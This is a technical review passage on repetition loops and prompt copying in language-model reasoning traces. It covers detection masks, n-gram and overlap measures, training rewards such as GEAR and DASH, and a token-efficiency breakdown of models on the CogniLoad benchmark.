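Kaiser and colleagues' May revision gives indirect evidence about repetition on CogniLoad. They measured the share of repeated 4-grams in the last stretch of each truncated run. The share averaged 50 per cent over CogniLoad's 7,568 truncated runs and 29 per cent over ZebraLogic's 2,166, but only 7 per cent on GSM8K and 8 per cent on ProofWriter. Many truncated runs on the first two benchmarks had evidently used up their budgets on repetition. But ordinary reasoning about a CogniLoad puzzle also repeats four-token phrases such as "wearing a green hat", so the CogniLoad figure overstates how much of the text was a true loop.

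### Why loops start and why they last

Pipis and colleagues propose that loops begin with errors in what the model learned. Suppose the right next step is hard to identify, while a safe step, such as restating a known fact, is easy to identify. If the easy step occurs with probability $p$ in the training data, and the model cannot distinguish the right step from $n-1$ others, its best prediction gives the easy step probability $p$ and each of the $n$ hard steps probability $(1-p)/n$.

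Pipis and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch to find paths through a graph with five branches. In the training data, the walker took the correct branch with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot tell the branches apart gives each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most likely move, so under greedy decoding the model does it repeatedly. They call this risk aversion. They found a second mechanism, in which several good moves are about equally likely but small errors favour the same one each time the model reaches a similar point.

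The evidence is thinner for real models. In one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a two-letter word. When Pipis and colleagues gave its teacher, QwQ-32B, the text before the final loop, the teacher continued without looping and made progress. In this single trace, the text alone was not enough to cause a loop.

Duan and colleagues attribute the start of a statement loop to an impasse, in which the model cannot solve the problem but does not stop. They compared 50 looping traces with 50 others and found that words like "But" and "Wait" became more frequent, and received more of the model's attention, just before repetition began. This is a correlation, and a model that is stuck for some other reason would also write "Wait" more often.

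Researchers agree more about why loops last. Each copy makes the next one more likely. Duan and colleagues observed that attention concentrates on the beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens, which in a loop are all copies.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show that the sampling method can then make a loop impossible to leave. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Once the loop's next token reaches the threshold by itself, it is the only candidate left. Chen and Wang repeated short texts up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models. Under top-p sampling, between 71 and 100 per cent of the texts were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, meaning that the model had no chance of leaving the loop. No texts were locked without the cut-off.

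### Loops that change their wording

A model can repeat its reasoning without repeating any 8-gram. Before OpenThinker3-1.5B began to repeat one statement about two-letter words, it had derived the same fact several times. On another problem, which asked for numbers divisible by 22, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Pipis and colleagues count both as looping behaviour, but their 30-gram test would miss both until the model began to repeat the same wording.

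Duan and colleagues studied this earlier phase by sorting sentences into 200 clusters according to how similar the model's internal representations of them were. The traces were cycling through the same few clusters in different words well before the first verbatim repeat. An n-gram rule compares only the words, so it finds no matches at this stage. Compression does slightly better when the reworded sentences share phrases, but not when the model uses new ones.

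The clusters could provide an early warning of loops. Duan and colleagues trained a classifier on the same internal representations and flagged a trace when the classifier's score stayed high for several sentences. Across eight models, this method flagged 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops in advance, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. It also flagged 24 to 34 per cent of the traces that never looped, which is a high false-alarm rate for a tool that might interrupt them. The method needs access to the model's internals, whereas the masks and zlib need only the text.

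Other definitions try to allow for changed wording. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a trace as a loop despite small substitutions, provided the pattern continues and the trace reaches its token limit. A deliberate restatement followed by a normal ending does not count. Unlike the masks, this rule keeps a single check of a result from being counted as repetition. Traces in which the model reconsiders endlessly without repeating its words go into a separate category.

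*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes tight loops from soft ones, and its results show why detecting only one kind is not enough. On one prompt, a modified 31-billion-parameter model with a repetition penalty had no tight loops in eight runs but soft loops in four. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the same penalty raised the number of runs with tight loops from two to seven out of eight, yet many more runs ended naturally. Eight runs is a very small sample, but it includes traces that looped and then recovered.

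### Penalties during generation and training

The simplest remedy is to forbid repeated n-grams while the model is writing. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) does this with pruned reasoning models, which have had some of their parameters removed to save computation and tend to fall into loops. On a held-out set of mathematics problems, banning repeated 32-grams worked better than banning repeated 8-grams, so mathematical reasoning seems to sometimes require writing the same eight tokens twice. These n-grams are counted in the models' own tokens, so a run of eight is somewhat shorter than the eight words in the repetition mask.

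Chen and Wang found something similar with DRY, a widely used penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage. It lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks. When they instead based the penalty on how many times the same continuation had already occurred, accuracy stayed at its usual level. With this change, only one of 1,800 generations of structured text reached the length limit. The number of copies appears to be a better sign of a loop than the length of the match. This is a reason to doubt any mask that marks text at the second copy, and raising the threshold to, say, five would be easy to test.

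Developers can also penalize repetition during training. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for mathematics in which each response gets a repetition score between 0 and 1. The penalty is heavier when repetition starts earlier, presumably because an early loop wastes more of the response. Training a 7-billion-parameter model was more stable with the penalty than without it. The penalty was partly meant to stop the model from collapsing into a narrow range of outputs, a wider problem than loops in a single trace.

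A more targeted method is to train on the loops themselves. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centric models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters, calls them "doom loops" and describes a short training stage to reduce them. The developers collect looping responses from each model and turn them into pairs of preferred and rejected tokens. They train on these pairs with Final Token Preference Optimization, a method originally used to suppress overused phrases. It leaves the sensible text before the loop alone, whereas a score for the whole response would affect that text too.

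Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, score each segment of a trace separately. Their method, DASH, divides the trace wherever the model commits to an answer, for example by writing "the answer is 12", and compares each answer with the correct one. A segment that leads to a correct answer gets a reward. If the model then repeats that answer, each further confirmation gets a smaller reward, down to a small minimum, and a wrong answer in between resets the count. A segment that leads to a wrong answer gets a penalty that rises with each token, up to three times its starting value.

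This method handles rewording better than an n-gram rule because a fifth confirmation gets little credit however the model phrases it. But it needs a known correct answer and a trace that states intermediate answers. If a model spends 10,000 tokens repeating itself before its first answer, those tokens contain no answers to compare.

Lee and colleagues measure verbatim repetition as the highest n-gram overlap between sliding windows of the trace. They describe this as a way to capture loops in which the model rephrases without progress, but it can work only when the rephrased versions still share short runs of words. They use the measure to evaluate the trained models but leave it out of the reward, so a segment that repeats earlier text on the way to a first correct answer isn't penalized for the repetition.

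## Finding text copied from the prompt, and telling useful copying from waste

If a model copies a CogniLoad puzzle once, it gets nearly full grounded-span coverage. The repetition mask would miss much of the copy because it compares the trace only with itself. In February 2026, Kaiser and colleagues therefore used a third mask, which compares the trace with the prompt.

### Marking tokens and counting windows

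The program splits the prompt into plain lower-case words, as it does the trace, and lists every run of 12 consecutive words. It then marks each trace token that belongs to a 12-gram on that list. If $\mathcal N_{12}(x)$ is the set of 12-grams in the prompt $x$, and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the tokens of the trace, token $i$ is prompt-copied if

$$(y_j,\dots,y_{j+11})\in\mathcal N_{12}(x)\ \text{ for some } j\in\{i-11,\dots,i\}$$

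One copy is enough. It doesn't matter where in the prompt the words come from, or what the model does with them afterwards.

Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, use the same kind of lookup on much longer prompts, but count differently. They slide a window of $n$ tokens along the trace, one token at a time. If $w_i$ is the window that starts at token $i$, the overlap rate $O_n$ is the share of windows that also occur in the prompt:

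$$O_n(y,x)=\frac{|\{i: w_i\in\mathcal N_n(x)\}|}{m-n+1}$$

A copied passage of $k$ tokens adds $k$ tokens to the mask but only $k-n+1$ windows to the overlap rate. With $n=12$, an isolated 12-token copy in a 1,200-token trace therefore makes up 1 per cent of the tokens but less than 0.1 per cent of the windows. The two measures are nearly equal for passages of several hundred tokens.

### Why three words are too few

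Fang and colleagues use 3-grams to measure the overall volume of copying and 10-grams to pick out transcription. The Brent puzzle shows the difference. Here are three things a model might write about its second update:

- Own words: "Brent has purple gloves and last listened to electronic music, so update 2 fails."
- Copy: "People who wear purple gloves and last listened to classical music put on yellow gloves. Not Brent."
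- Altered copy: "People who wear purple gloves and who last listened to classical music put on yellow gloves. Not Brent."

| | 3-grams found in the prompt | 10-grams found in the prompt | Tokens marked by the 12-gram mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words | 5 of 12 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 14 |
| Copy | 13 of 15 | 6 of 8 | 15 of 17 |
| Altered copy | 11 of 16 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 18 |

The first sentence is a real inference, yet 42 per cent of its 3-grams are in the prompt, because it is hard to discuss Brent's music without a phrase like "last listened to". Longer n-grams don't match such short phrases. In the second example, the mask removes the quotation and keeps the verdict, "Not Brent", as it should. The third example shows a drawback of long n-grams. The extra "who" splits the copied text into runs of six and nine tokens, so neither 10-grams nor 12-grams detect it.

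Researchers used this kind of matching well before reasoning traces existed. In summarisation, they use the n-grams that a summary shares with its article to measure how far a system has copied sentences instead of writing new ones. Developers also search training data for long n-grams from test questions, since a match suggests that the model has already seen the question. Short matches are much weaker evidence. Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, searched the public training data of two families of small models for the first five words of various prompts. Even in their control group, they found matches for between 9 and 18 per cent of the prompts, and they warn against reading a match as strong evidence of leakage.

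### Copying in long prompts

Fang and colleagues measured copying on GSM-Infinite, a benchmark whose generator places an arithmetic word problem among many other numerical statements. Each problem takes 10 to 20 operations, and the prompts come in four sizes, from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. They tested seven models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B and three versions of Qwen3.5.

All seven models copied more as the prompt grew. At 8,000 tokens, the 3-gram overlap rate ranged from 20.0 per cent for Claude to 43.7 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. At 64,000 tokens, Claude was still the lowest at 29.7 per cent, while Qwen-3.5-Plus had risen from 41.5 to 70.8 per cent. Part of this rise may be due to chance, because a prompt eight times as long contains more 3-grams for a trace to match. But chance can't explain Qwen3.5-9B's *10-gram* rate of 52.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens.

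They then checked whether heavy copying goes with wrong answers, mainly using DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64,000 tokens. The table shows their total counts for 1,050 runs.

| 10-gram overlap rate | Runs | Correct | Correct, 10 operations | Correct, 15 to 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 208 | 55% | 63% | 48% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 64% | 69% | 59% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 11% | 6% | 16% |
| 0.6 and above | 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

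Accuracy is highest when the overlap rate is between 0.2 and 0.4, where most runs fall, rather than in the runs that copied least. Above 0.4, accuracy falls sharply and traces get longer, from about 21,000 tokens below that level to more than 58,000 in the group with the highest overlap.

The collapse affects only the 121 of 1,050 runs that reached 0.4. If those runs had been right as often as the runs between 0.2 and 0.4, overall accuracy would have risen usefully, from 56 to 62 per cent. But about three quarters of the wrong answers came from runs below 0.4, so most of this model's errors must have some other source.

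### Whether copying causes the errors

Hard problems could lead a model both to copy more and to answer wrongly. To check this, Fang and colleagues grouped the runs by the number of operations the problem required. The drop above 0.4 appears at every level, so the number of operations does not explain it. This control is reasonable but incomplete, since one ten-operation problem may be much harder for a model than another.

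Truncation is a bigger concern. For Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, most of the runs with high overlap used up their token budget. A run with no answer counts as wrong, so part of the link between copying and error comes from runs that ran out of tokens. Copying may have caused these failures by using up the budget, or it may have started only after the reasoning had gone wrong, in runs that would have failed anyway. The same problem may affect the DeepSeek results, since those traces are very long.

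A better test would look only at finished runs, following Kaiser and colleagues, who separate how often a model finishes from how often its finished answers are right. The Claude results come closest to such a test, because accuracy fell at higher overlap even though the traces did not get longer. But 94 per cent of Claude's runs had an overlap rate below 0.2, so the result depends on a small number of runs.

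Experimental evidence suggests that copying can continue by itself once it has begun. Okulska and colleagues studied small models that sometimes answer a prompt by repeating it. They took 128 prompts that had not triggered this behaviour and forced each reply to begin with the first few tokens of the prompt. With five forced tokens, Gemma 3n and Qwen3.5 4B each copied at least 40 per cent of the prompt in about 40 per cent of their replies. With two, they did so in 16 and 13 per cent of replies, respectively.

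Okulska and colleagues also switched off the 16 attention heads (the parts of a model that look up earlier text) that scored highest for continuing a repeated pattern. On prompts that provoke copying, Gemma's copying rate fell from 5 per cent to zero, while switching off 16 random heads barely changed it. These models were answering short prompts, so the result may not hold for long traces. If it does, some of the transcription in long traces may begin with a useful quotation that the model fails to end.

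### Evidence and distractors

The overlap rate treats a sentence that the model needs in the same way as one that it should ignore. GSM-Infinite makes it possible to separate them, because the generator records where the relevant statements are. Fang and colleagues divide each prompt into key evidence $E$ and distractors $D$ and compute

$$r=\frac{O_{10}(y,E)}{O_{10}(y,D)}$$

For DeepSeek-V3.2, correct runs had clearly higher ratios than incorrect ones. The correct runs copied more of the evidence and less of the distractors. In five of the six other models, the median ratio was also higher for correct runs. The exception was again Claude, which copied so little that its ratio was based on very little text.

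The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the prompt is evidence. Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens of evidence and 63,500 tokens of distractors. A model that copies the whole prompt once gets a ratio of about 0.008, so a ratio of 0.5 would show strong selection even though most of the copied text is irrelevant. The same ratio would show much less selection in a short prompt where evidence makes up a larger share. The ratio is also undefined for a trace that copies no distractors, and a model can raise it by repeatedly quoting one relevant sentence.

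A high ratio could be a result of understanding the problem as easily as a cause of solving it, because a model that knows which facts matter will quote them. A model can also find the relevant facts and still fail to use them well. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, by padding 1,000 multiple-choice questions to 30,000 tokens. When asked to recite the question and its evidence, the model did so without error for 970 of them, yet its accuracy was 24.2 per cent lower than on the short versions.

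The ratio would not transfer easily to CogniLoad. A program could use the puzzle generator's information to label the updates that change the person in the question as evidence and the rest as distractors. But a solver has to check the distractors too, so a model that quoted each one and correctly rejected it would get a poor ratio even though its reasoning was sound.

### Rewarding evidence and penalising distractors

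Fang and colleagues next turned their measure into a training signal. GEAR, short for Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward, adds two terms to the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+\alpha\,O_n(y,E)-\beta\,O_n(y,D)$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standard weights are $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.3$. The standard n-gram length is $n=3$, because 3-grams give the model feedback on more of its text. An n-gram that occurs in both parts of the prompt does not count towards the penalty. A correct answer with 20 per cent overlap with the evidence and 10 per cent with the distractors receives a reward of $1+0.02-0.03=0.99$.

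A correct trace always scores higher than a wrong one, since even a correct trace made entirely of distractors would score at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1. But the training method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, compares eight attempts at the same problem. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their scores differ only in the overlap terms, which may be why such small weights had large effects.

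The training set had 3,200 problems with prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Two thousand came from generators that record the evidence automatically. For the other 1,200, Fang and colleagues took ordinary documents, picked one to three short passages at random, and had a language model write a question that those passages answer. They kept a question only if a model could answer it from the passages alone. Choosing the passages first avoids searching a long document for the evidence afterwards.

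They trained three Qwen3.5 models and tested them on benchmarks not in the training set, four at 32,000 tokens and five at 128,000. The table gives average scores.

| Model and context | Before training | Accuracy reward only | With evidence reward | With evidence reward and distractor penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, 32k | 68.7 | 78.5 | 73.4 | 81.3 |
| 9B, 128k | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
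| 35B-A3B, 32k | 73.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| 35B-A3B, 128k | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| 27B, 32k | 75.2 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| 27B, 128k | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

The full reward beat the accuracy reward by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Fang and colleagues note that the gains are larger at 128,000 tokens, but one of the five benchmarks, AA-LCR, is included only at that length. On the four benchmarks common to both lengths, the 27B model gained less at 128,000 tokens (0.9 points against 1.5), while the other two models still gained more.

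The evidence reward without the penalty lowered every average, by up to 8.3 points. The largest loss was on GraphWalks, a test of following paths through a graph described in text, where the 9B model fell from 86.0 to 60.8 at 128,000 tokens. Using the penalty alone ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.3$) also lowered the 9B model's average at 32,000 tokens, from 78.5 with no overlap terms to 72.0.

Fang and colleagues say the evidence reward fails because the model copies from everywhere in the prompt, which captures the evidence along with everything else. This explanation does not fit their formula well. The overlap rate is a share of the trace, so copying distractors dilutes it, except where they contain the same 3-grams as the evidence. The surest way to raise the rate is to quote the evidence repeatedly, which the reward does not penalize.

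The measurements of the trained 35B-A3B model fit either account. On Ruler, a set of synthetic retrieval tasks, adding the evidence reward hardly changed the overlap rate with the whole prompt (35.7 per cent before, 36.6 after), but the average trace grew from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, so the model copied about twice as much text in total. With the full reward, the rate fell to 27.0 per cent and the average length to 2,066 tokens.

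Correct traces overlapped more with the evidence when overlap wasn't rewarded, but models trained to increase the overlap got worse. The penalty fixed this only when its weight was high enough. With $\alpha$ and the penalty weight both at 0.1 or both at 0.3, the 9B model scored 78.4 and 78.6, no real improvement over the accuracy reward. Raising the penalty weight to 0.5 with $\alpha$ at 0.1 gave 80.5. The choice of $n$ mattered less, with 5-grams and 10-grams giving 80.0 and 79.8.

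One Ruler task asks for the three most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words. The untrained model copied the list until it ran out of tokens, with an overlap rate of 97.6 per cent. After training on accuracy alone, the model stopped copying but repeated a single word until it ran out of tokens, with an overlap rate of zero. The GEAR model answered correctly in 2,920 tokens, with an overlap rate of 0.6 per cent. Its published excerpt lists "counting" as a step but contains no counts, so a low overlap rate does not show that the trace displays the work.

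Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, did get gains from rewarding quotations without a distractor penalty. Their models quote passages from long documents as they reason. A separate model, which does not change during training, measures how much easier each quotation $s$ is to predict when it can see the question $x$ and the documents $c$:

$$r(s)=1-\frac{\mathcal L(s\mid x,c)}{\mathcal L(s)}$$

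Here $\mathcal L$ is the average surprise per token, and the trace's score is the mean score of its distinct quotations. Compared with rewarding only the outcome, this reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 32.8 to 36.2 and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 30.4 to 35.4 on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents.

The formula seems a poor test of relevance, because a model can easily predict almost any passage that is in its context. The averaging may matter more. Repeating a quotation does not increase the reward, and neither does adding another with the same score, so the model has no incentive to fill its trace with quotations.

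### When restating the question helps

A second copy of the question might be useful because most language models process text from left to right. When a model processes the first words of a prompt, it cannot use the later ones. If the prompt appears twice, the model can use the whole first copy when it processes each word of the second.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this by sending each prompt twice in the same input. Across seven models answering without step-by-step reasoning, repetition was significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. On a task asking for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33 to 97.33 per cent. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length was not the cause.

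When the models reasoned step by step, the benefit of repeating the prompt nearly disappeared. Repetition helped in 5 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no clear difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because such reasoning often begins by repeating part of the prompt. If they are right, the copy at the start of a trace serves the same purpose as a second copy in the input, but it takes longer to produce because the model has to generate it one token at a time.

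These results build on older prompting methods. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that repeating the question helped consistently, except in some tests with ChatGPT. *EchoPrompt* (2023) has the model rephrase the question before answering, but asking for several rephrasings shifted its focus from reasoning to rephrasing. The effect also depends on the model. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, repeating the prompt helped a GPT model that was not reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku.

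*Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models restate the question without being asked. On GSM8K, three open models did this in 71 to 86 per cent of their traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right 63.8 per cent of the time when it restated the question and 57.2 per cent when it didn't, but the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty.

Their experiment is more informative. They took failed traces without a restatement, cut each one in half, and let the model continue from there, either directly or after the inserted phrase "now I need to look back at the question again". With the phrase, the share of correct answers rose from 15.9 to 26.2 per cent for the DeepSeek model and from 21.3 to 29.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B. A Qwen base model with no reasoning training stayed at 10.6 per cent.

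This shows that the phrase helped, though it is less certain that restating the question was the reason. The phrase does not contain the question, and the experiment did not compare it with a neutral interruption of the same length. Any remark that interrupted a failing line of reasoning might have helped a little. The experiment also used only failed traces, so it could not show whether looking back ever makes a successful one fail.

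Hao and colleagues also trained models on the same worked solutions with and without an opening restatement. On GSM8K, the Qwen3-8B base model scored 94.2 per cent with restatements and 90.8 per cent without, and the standard Qwen3-8B scored 93.1 per cent with them and 90.3 per cent without. The DeepSeek model scored lower with restatements under strict scoring, at 78.2 per cent against 80.5, and there was practically no difference under looser scoring. So the benefit is fairly well supported for the Qwen models but not in general.

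Copying can also help with long documents. *Training With "Paraphrasing the Original Text" Teaches LLM to Better Retrieve* (2023) cites an Anthropic result in which adding the sentence "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context" raised Claude 2.1's accuracy on long documents from 27 to 98 per cent. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) requires the model to quote evidence word for word, then reason only from what it has quoted.

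Du and colleagues had models recite the relevant text from a document, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contained the recitation but not the original document. On arithmetic problems padded to about 26,000 tokens, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on one of the Ruler question-answering tasks. The improvement probably comes from discarding the irrelevant text, since the second prompt is much shorter. Quoting the prompt inside an ordinary trace does not remove that text.

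The 12-gram mask would leave many useful restatements unmasked because models often paraphrase. In an example from Hao and colleagues, the user asks the model to "determine the radius of a cylindrical can", and the trace begins by saying that the problem is asking for that radius. The longest run of words shared by the two sentences is six words. To find such restatements, Hao and colleagues had to train a classifier that compares the meaning of the question with that of the first 32 words of the trace.

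When a model restates the question word for word, the effect on a score depends on the length of the trace. Hao and colleagues measured restatements averaging about 219 tokens, roughly 2 per cent of a 10,000-token CogniLoad trace. In their training solutions for GSM8K, which averaged 175 tokens with the restatement and 136 without, the restatement made up 22 per cent. A mask that counted all restated text as waste would therefore penalise short traces far more than long ones.

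## Combining the labels into one score

In the February 2026 version of *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser and colleagues combined the three masks into a single label. A signal token is one that the program has marked as grounded and has not marked as repetitive or prompt-copied. If $G$, $R$ and $C$ are the sets of grounded, repetitive and prompt-copied tokens in a trace of $L$ tokens, the signal fraction is

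$$\sigma=\frac{|G\setminus(R\cup C)|}{L}$$

### A 60-token trace worked by hand

Suppose a model writes 60 tokens about Brent's gloves. It quotes part of an update, writes the same ten-token line twice, adds some new reasoning about the gloves, and makes a few remarks that are not near any task value.

| Part of the trace | Tokens | Grounded | Repetitive | Prompt-copied | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
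| Quotation from the prompt | 15 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Line about the gloves, first copy | 10 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Line about the gloves, second copy | 10 | yes | yes | no | no |
| New reasoning about the gloves | 15 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Other remarks | 10 | no | no | no | no |

Grounded-span coverage is 50/60, or 0.83, but the signal fraction is 15/60, or 0.25. If the repetition mask left the first copy of the line unmasked, the signal fraction would be 25/60, or 0.42, which is two thirds higher.

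The signal fraction excludes quotation as well as repetition, so it can be lower than coverage minus repetition. Here, grounded repetition is 20/60, or 0.33, and subtracting it from coverage leaves 0.50, twice the signal fraction. The extra 0.25 is the quotation, which is grounded and occurs only once in the trace.

### From one trace to a whole model

The trace-quality factor, $q_{\text{trace}}$, is the share of signal in all of a model's traces taken together. If $T$ is the number of tokens the model generated for a puzzle, then

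$$q_{\text{trace}}=\frac{\mathbb E[T\sigma]}{\mathbb E[T]}$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over puzzles. Long traces count for more than short ones. Take a model with one trace of 1,000 tokens and a signal fraction of 0.6, and another of 9,000 tokens and a signal fraction of 0.1. The plain average is 0.35, but $q_{\text{trace}}$ is 1,500/10,000, or 0.15. This is a second reason why a model's average coverage minus its average grounded repetition need not equal its $q_{\text{trace}}$.

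Weighting by tokens makes sense for measuring cost, since a developer pays for every token. But it gives failed runs more influence, because they tend to be longer. Across the 25 models that Kaiser and colleagues tested on CogniLoad, finished runs with wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as those with right answers, and 1.86 times as long for GPT-5.

### How $q_{\text{trace}}$ enters token efficiency

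Token efficiency, $E_0$, is the number of correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens. Kaiser and colleagues first split it into three terms:

$$E_0=1000\cdot\frac{r_{\text{ctx}}\,r_{\text{logic}}}{\mathbb E[T]}$$

Here $r_{\text{ctx}}$ is the share of runs that finish within the token budget, $r_{\text{logic}}$ is the share of finished runs that are correct, and $\mathbb E[T]$ is the average number of tokens per run.

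OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro show why the split is useful. They are almost equally accurate, at 76 and 75 per cent, but o4-mini gives 0.123 correct answers per 1,000 tokens and Gemini gives 0.052. Almost all of this gap comes from length, because Gemini generates 2.3 times as many tokens. Gemini finishes fewer of its runs (77 per cent, against 98 per cent for o4-mini) but is right more often when it does finish (97 per cent, against 78 per cent), so these two differences nearly cancel.

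A long trace may be reasonable for a long puzzle, so the next step is to divide the trace's length by the work in the puzzle. For CogniLoad, Kaiser and colleagues define the workload $W$ as the number of conditions in all the updates plus the number of changes to the person in the question. The two-update puzzle about Brent has three conditions, and only the first update changes him, so $W=3+1=4$. A model that uses 80 tokens on the puzzle has an overhead of $80/4=20$ tokens per unit of work. This is also the average overhead of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the most efficient open model in the study. The averages for all 25 models range from 14 to 127.

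Average length is then the product of three terms:

$$\mathbb E[T]=\mathbb E[W]\cdot\overline{VO}\cdot\kappa$$

$\overline{VO}$ is the average overhead, and $\kappa$, the coupling, measures whether overhead rises or falls as puzzles get bigger. A $\kappa$ of 1 means overhead is unrelated to puzzle size. All 25 models have a $\kappa$ between 0.24 and 0.60, so they write less per unit of work on bigger puzzles.

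The token budget must explain part of this. The largest puzzles have about 2,700 units of work, so a model that used all 32,768 tokens would have only about 12 per unit. Kaiser and colleagues also considered whether models give up early on hard puzzles. Wrong answers are longer, which is evidence against this being the only cause.

When traces are visible, the same breakdown can use signal tokens instead of all tokens:

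$$E_0=1000\cdot\frac{r_{\text{ctx}}\,r_{\text{logic}}\,q_{\text{trace}}}{\mathbb E[W]\cdot\overline{VO}_{\text{sig}}\cdot\kappa_{\text{sig}}}$$

$\overline{VO}_{\text{sig}}$ is the average number of signal tokens per unit of work, and $\kappa_{\text{sig}}$ is the coupling for signal tokens. The formula distinguishes a model that writes a lot of signal from one that writes a little signal and a lot of padding.

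This equation is exact for any set of labels, even bad ones, so the fact that it holds is no evidence that the labels pick out useful reasoning. If a program labelled tokens as signal by tossing a coin, $q_{\text{trace}}$ would be about 0.5, the signal overhead would be about half the total overhead, and $E_0$ would be unchanged.

### What the masks found

Kaiser and colleagues applied the masks to 142,800 traces from twelve models. Average coverage ranged only from 0.54 to 0.78, while $q_{\text{trace}}$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.54. Traces from all twelve models often included task material, but the models differed much more in how much of that material was repeated or copied.

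Models with a higher $q_{\text{trace}}$ also tended to be more accurate. Ranking the twelve models on both measures gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.64, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. Kaiser and colleagues don't report this figure, which was calculated from the published tables. It is very uncertain because there are only twelve models, and its approximate 95 per cent interval is 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation also compares different models, so it can't show whether a given model's cleaner traces are more likely to be right.

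### Three models with different problems

Kaiser and colleagues illustrate the breakdown with three models, which the table compares with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Each number is the factor by which a term changes the model's efficiency relative to that baseline, so a number below 1 is a disadvantage. The factors come from the averages in the May revision, which uses compression instead of the masks.

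| Term | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing within the budget | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Correctness when finished | 0.34 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| $q_{\text{trace}}$ | 0.29 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| Signal tokens per unit of work | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Coupling | 1.91 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| Overall efficiency | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generates 3.2 times as many tokens as the 70-billion-parameter model. Multiplying each model's average length by its $q_{\text{trace}}$ gives about 760 tokens for the small model and 840 for the large one. By this measure, repetition accounts for all of the extra length. Removing the repetition would not make the small model a good solver, because it is wrong in four out of five finished runs.

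In the published excerpt, the question is what Veronica last ate. The model copies her initial state correctly and then tries to copy an update, but writes one in which people wear a purple hat, a blue hat and a yellow hat. The generator can't produce such an update, because it uses each category at most once among the conditions. The masks would wrongly count most of this invented text as signal until the model starts repeating itself. The text is full of clothes and colours, so it is grounded, and it doesn't match the prompt for long enough to count as copied.

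Kaiser and colleagues used the decoding settings that each provider recommends, so greedy decoding, which led to many loops in tests by Pipis and colleagues, is unlikely to explain this model's repetition. However, the model's published averages are inconsistent. Its finished runs average about 10,800 tokens, and about 6 per cent of its runs are truncated. For the overall average to be 14,690, the truncated runs would need to average more than 70,000 tokens, over twice the budget. One of these figures may be wrong, or the budget may not have applied to every run. Since $q_{\text{trace}}$ depends heavily on the longest runs, this model's value is less certain than the others.

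**EXAONE-Deep-32B** almost always finishes, and its text is slightly less repetitive than the reference model's. But it writes too much, using 15.4 signal tokens per unit of work compared with the reference model's 4.0. Kaiser and colleagues call this dense but costly verbosity.

"Dense" only means that the text is hard to compress. In the excerpt about Anna and the port, the model rejects the updates it quotes without naming a condition that failed, even for update 30, which has eight conditions. Each quotation contains a new combination of clothes, books and films, which keeps the compression ratio up even though the model adds only one or two words of its own. The extra length does not seem to help much, since the model's right and wrong answers are almost equally long, at 10,985 and 11,026 tokens.

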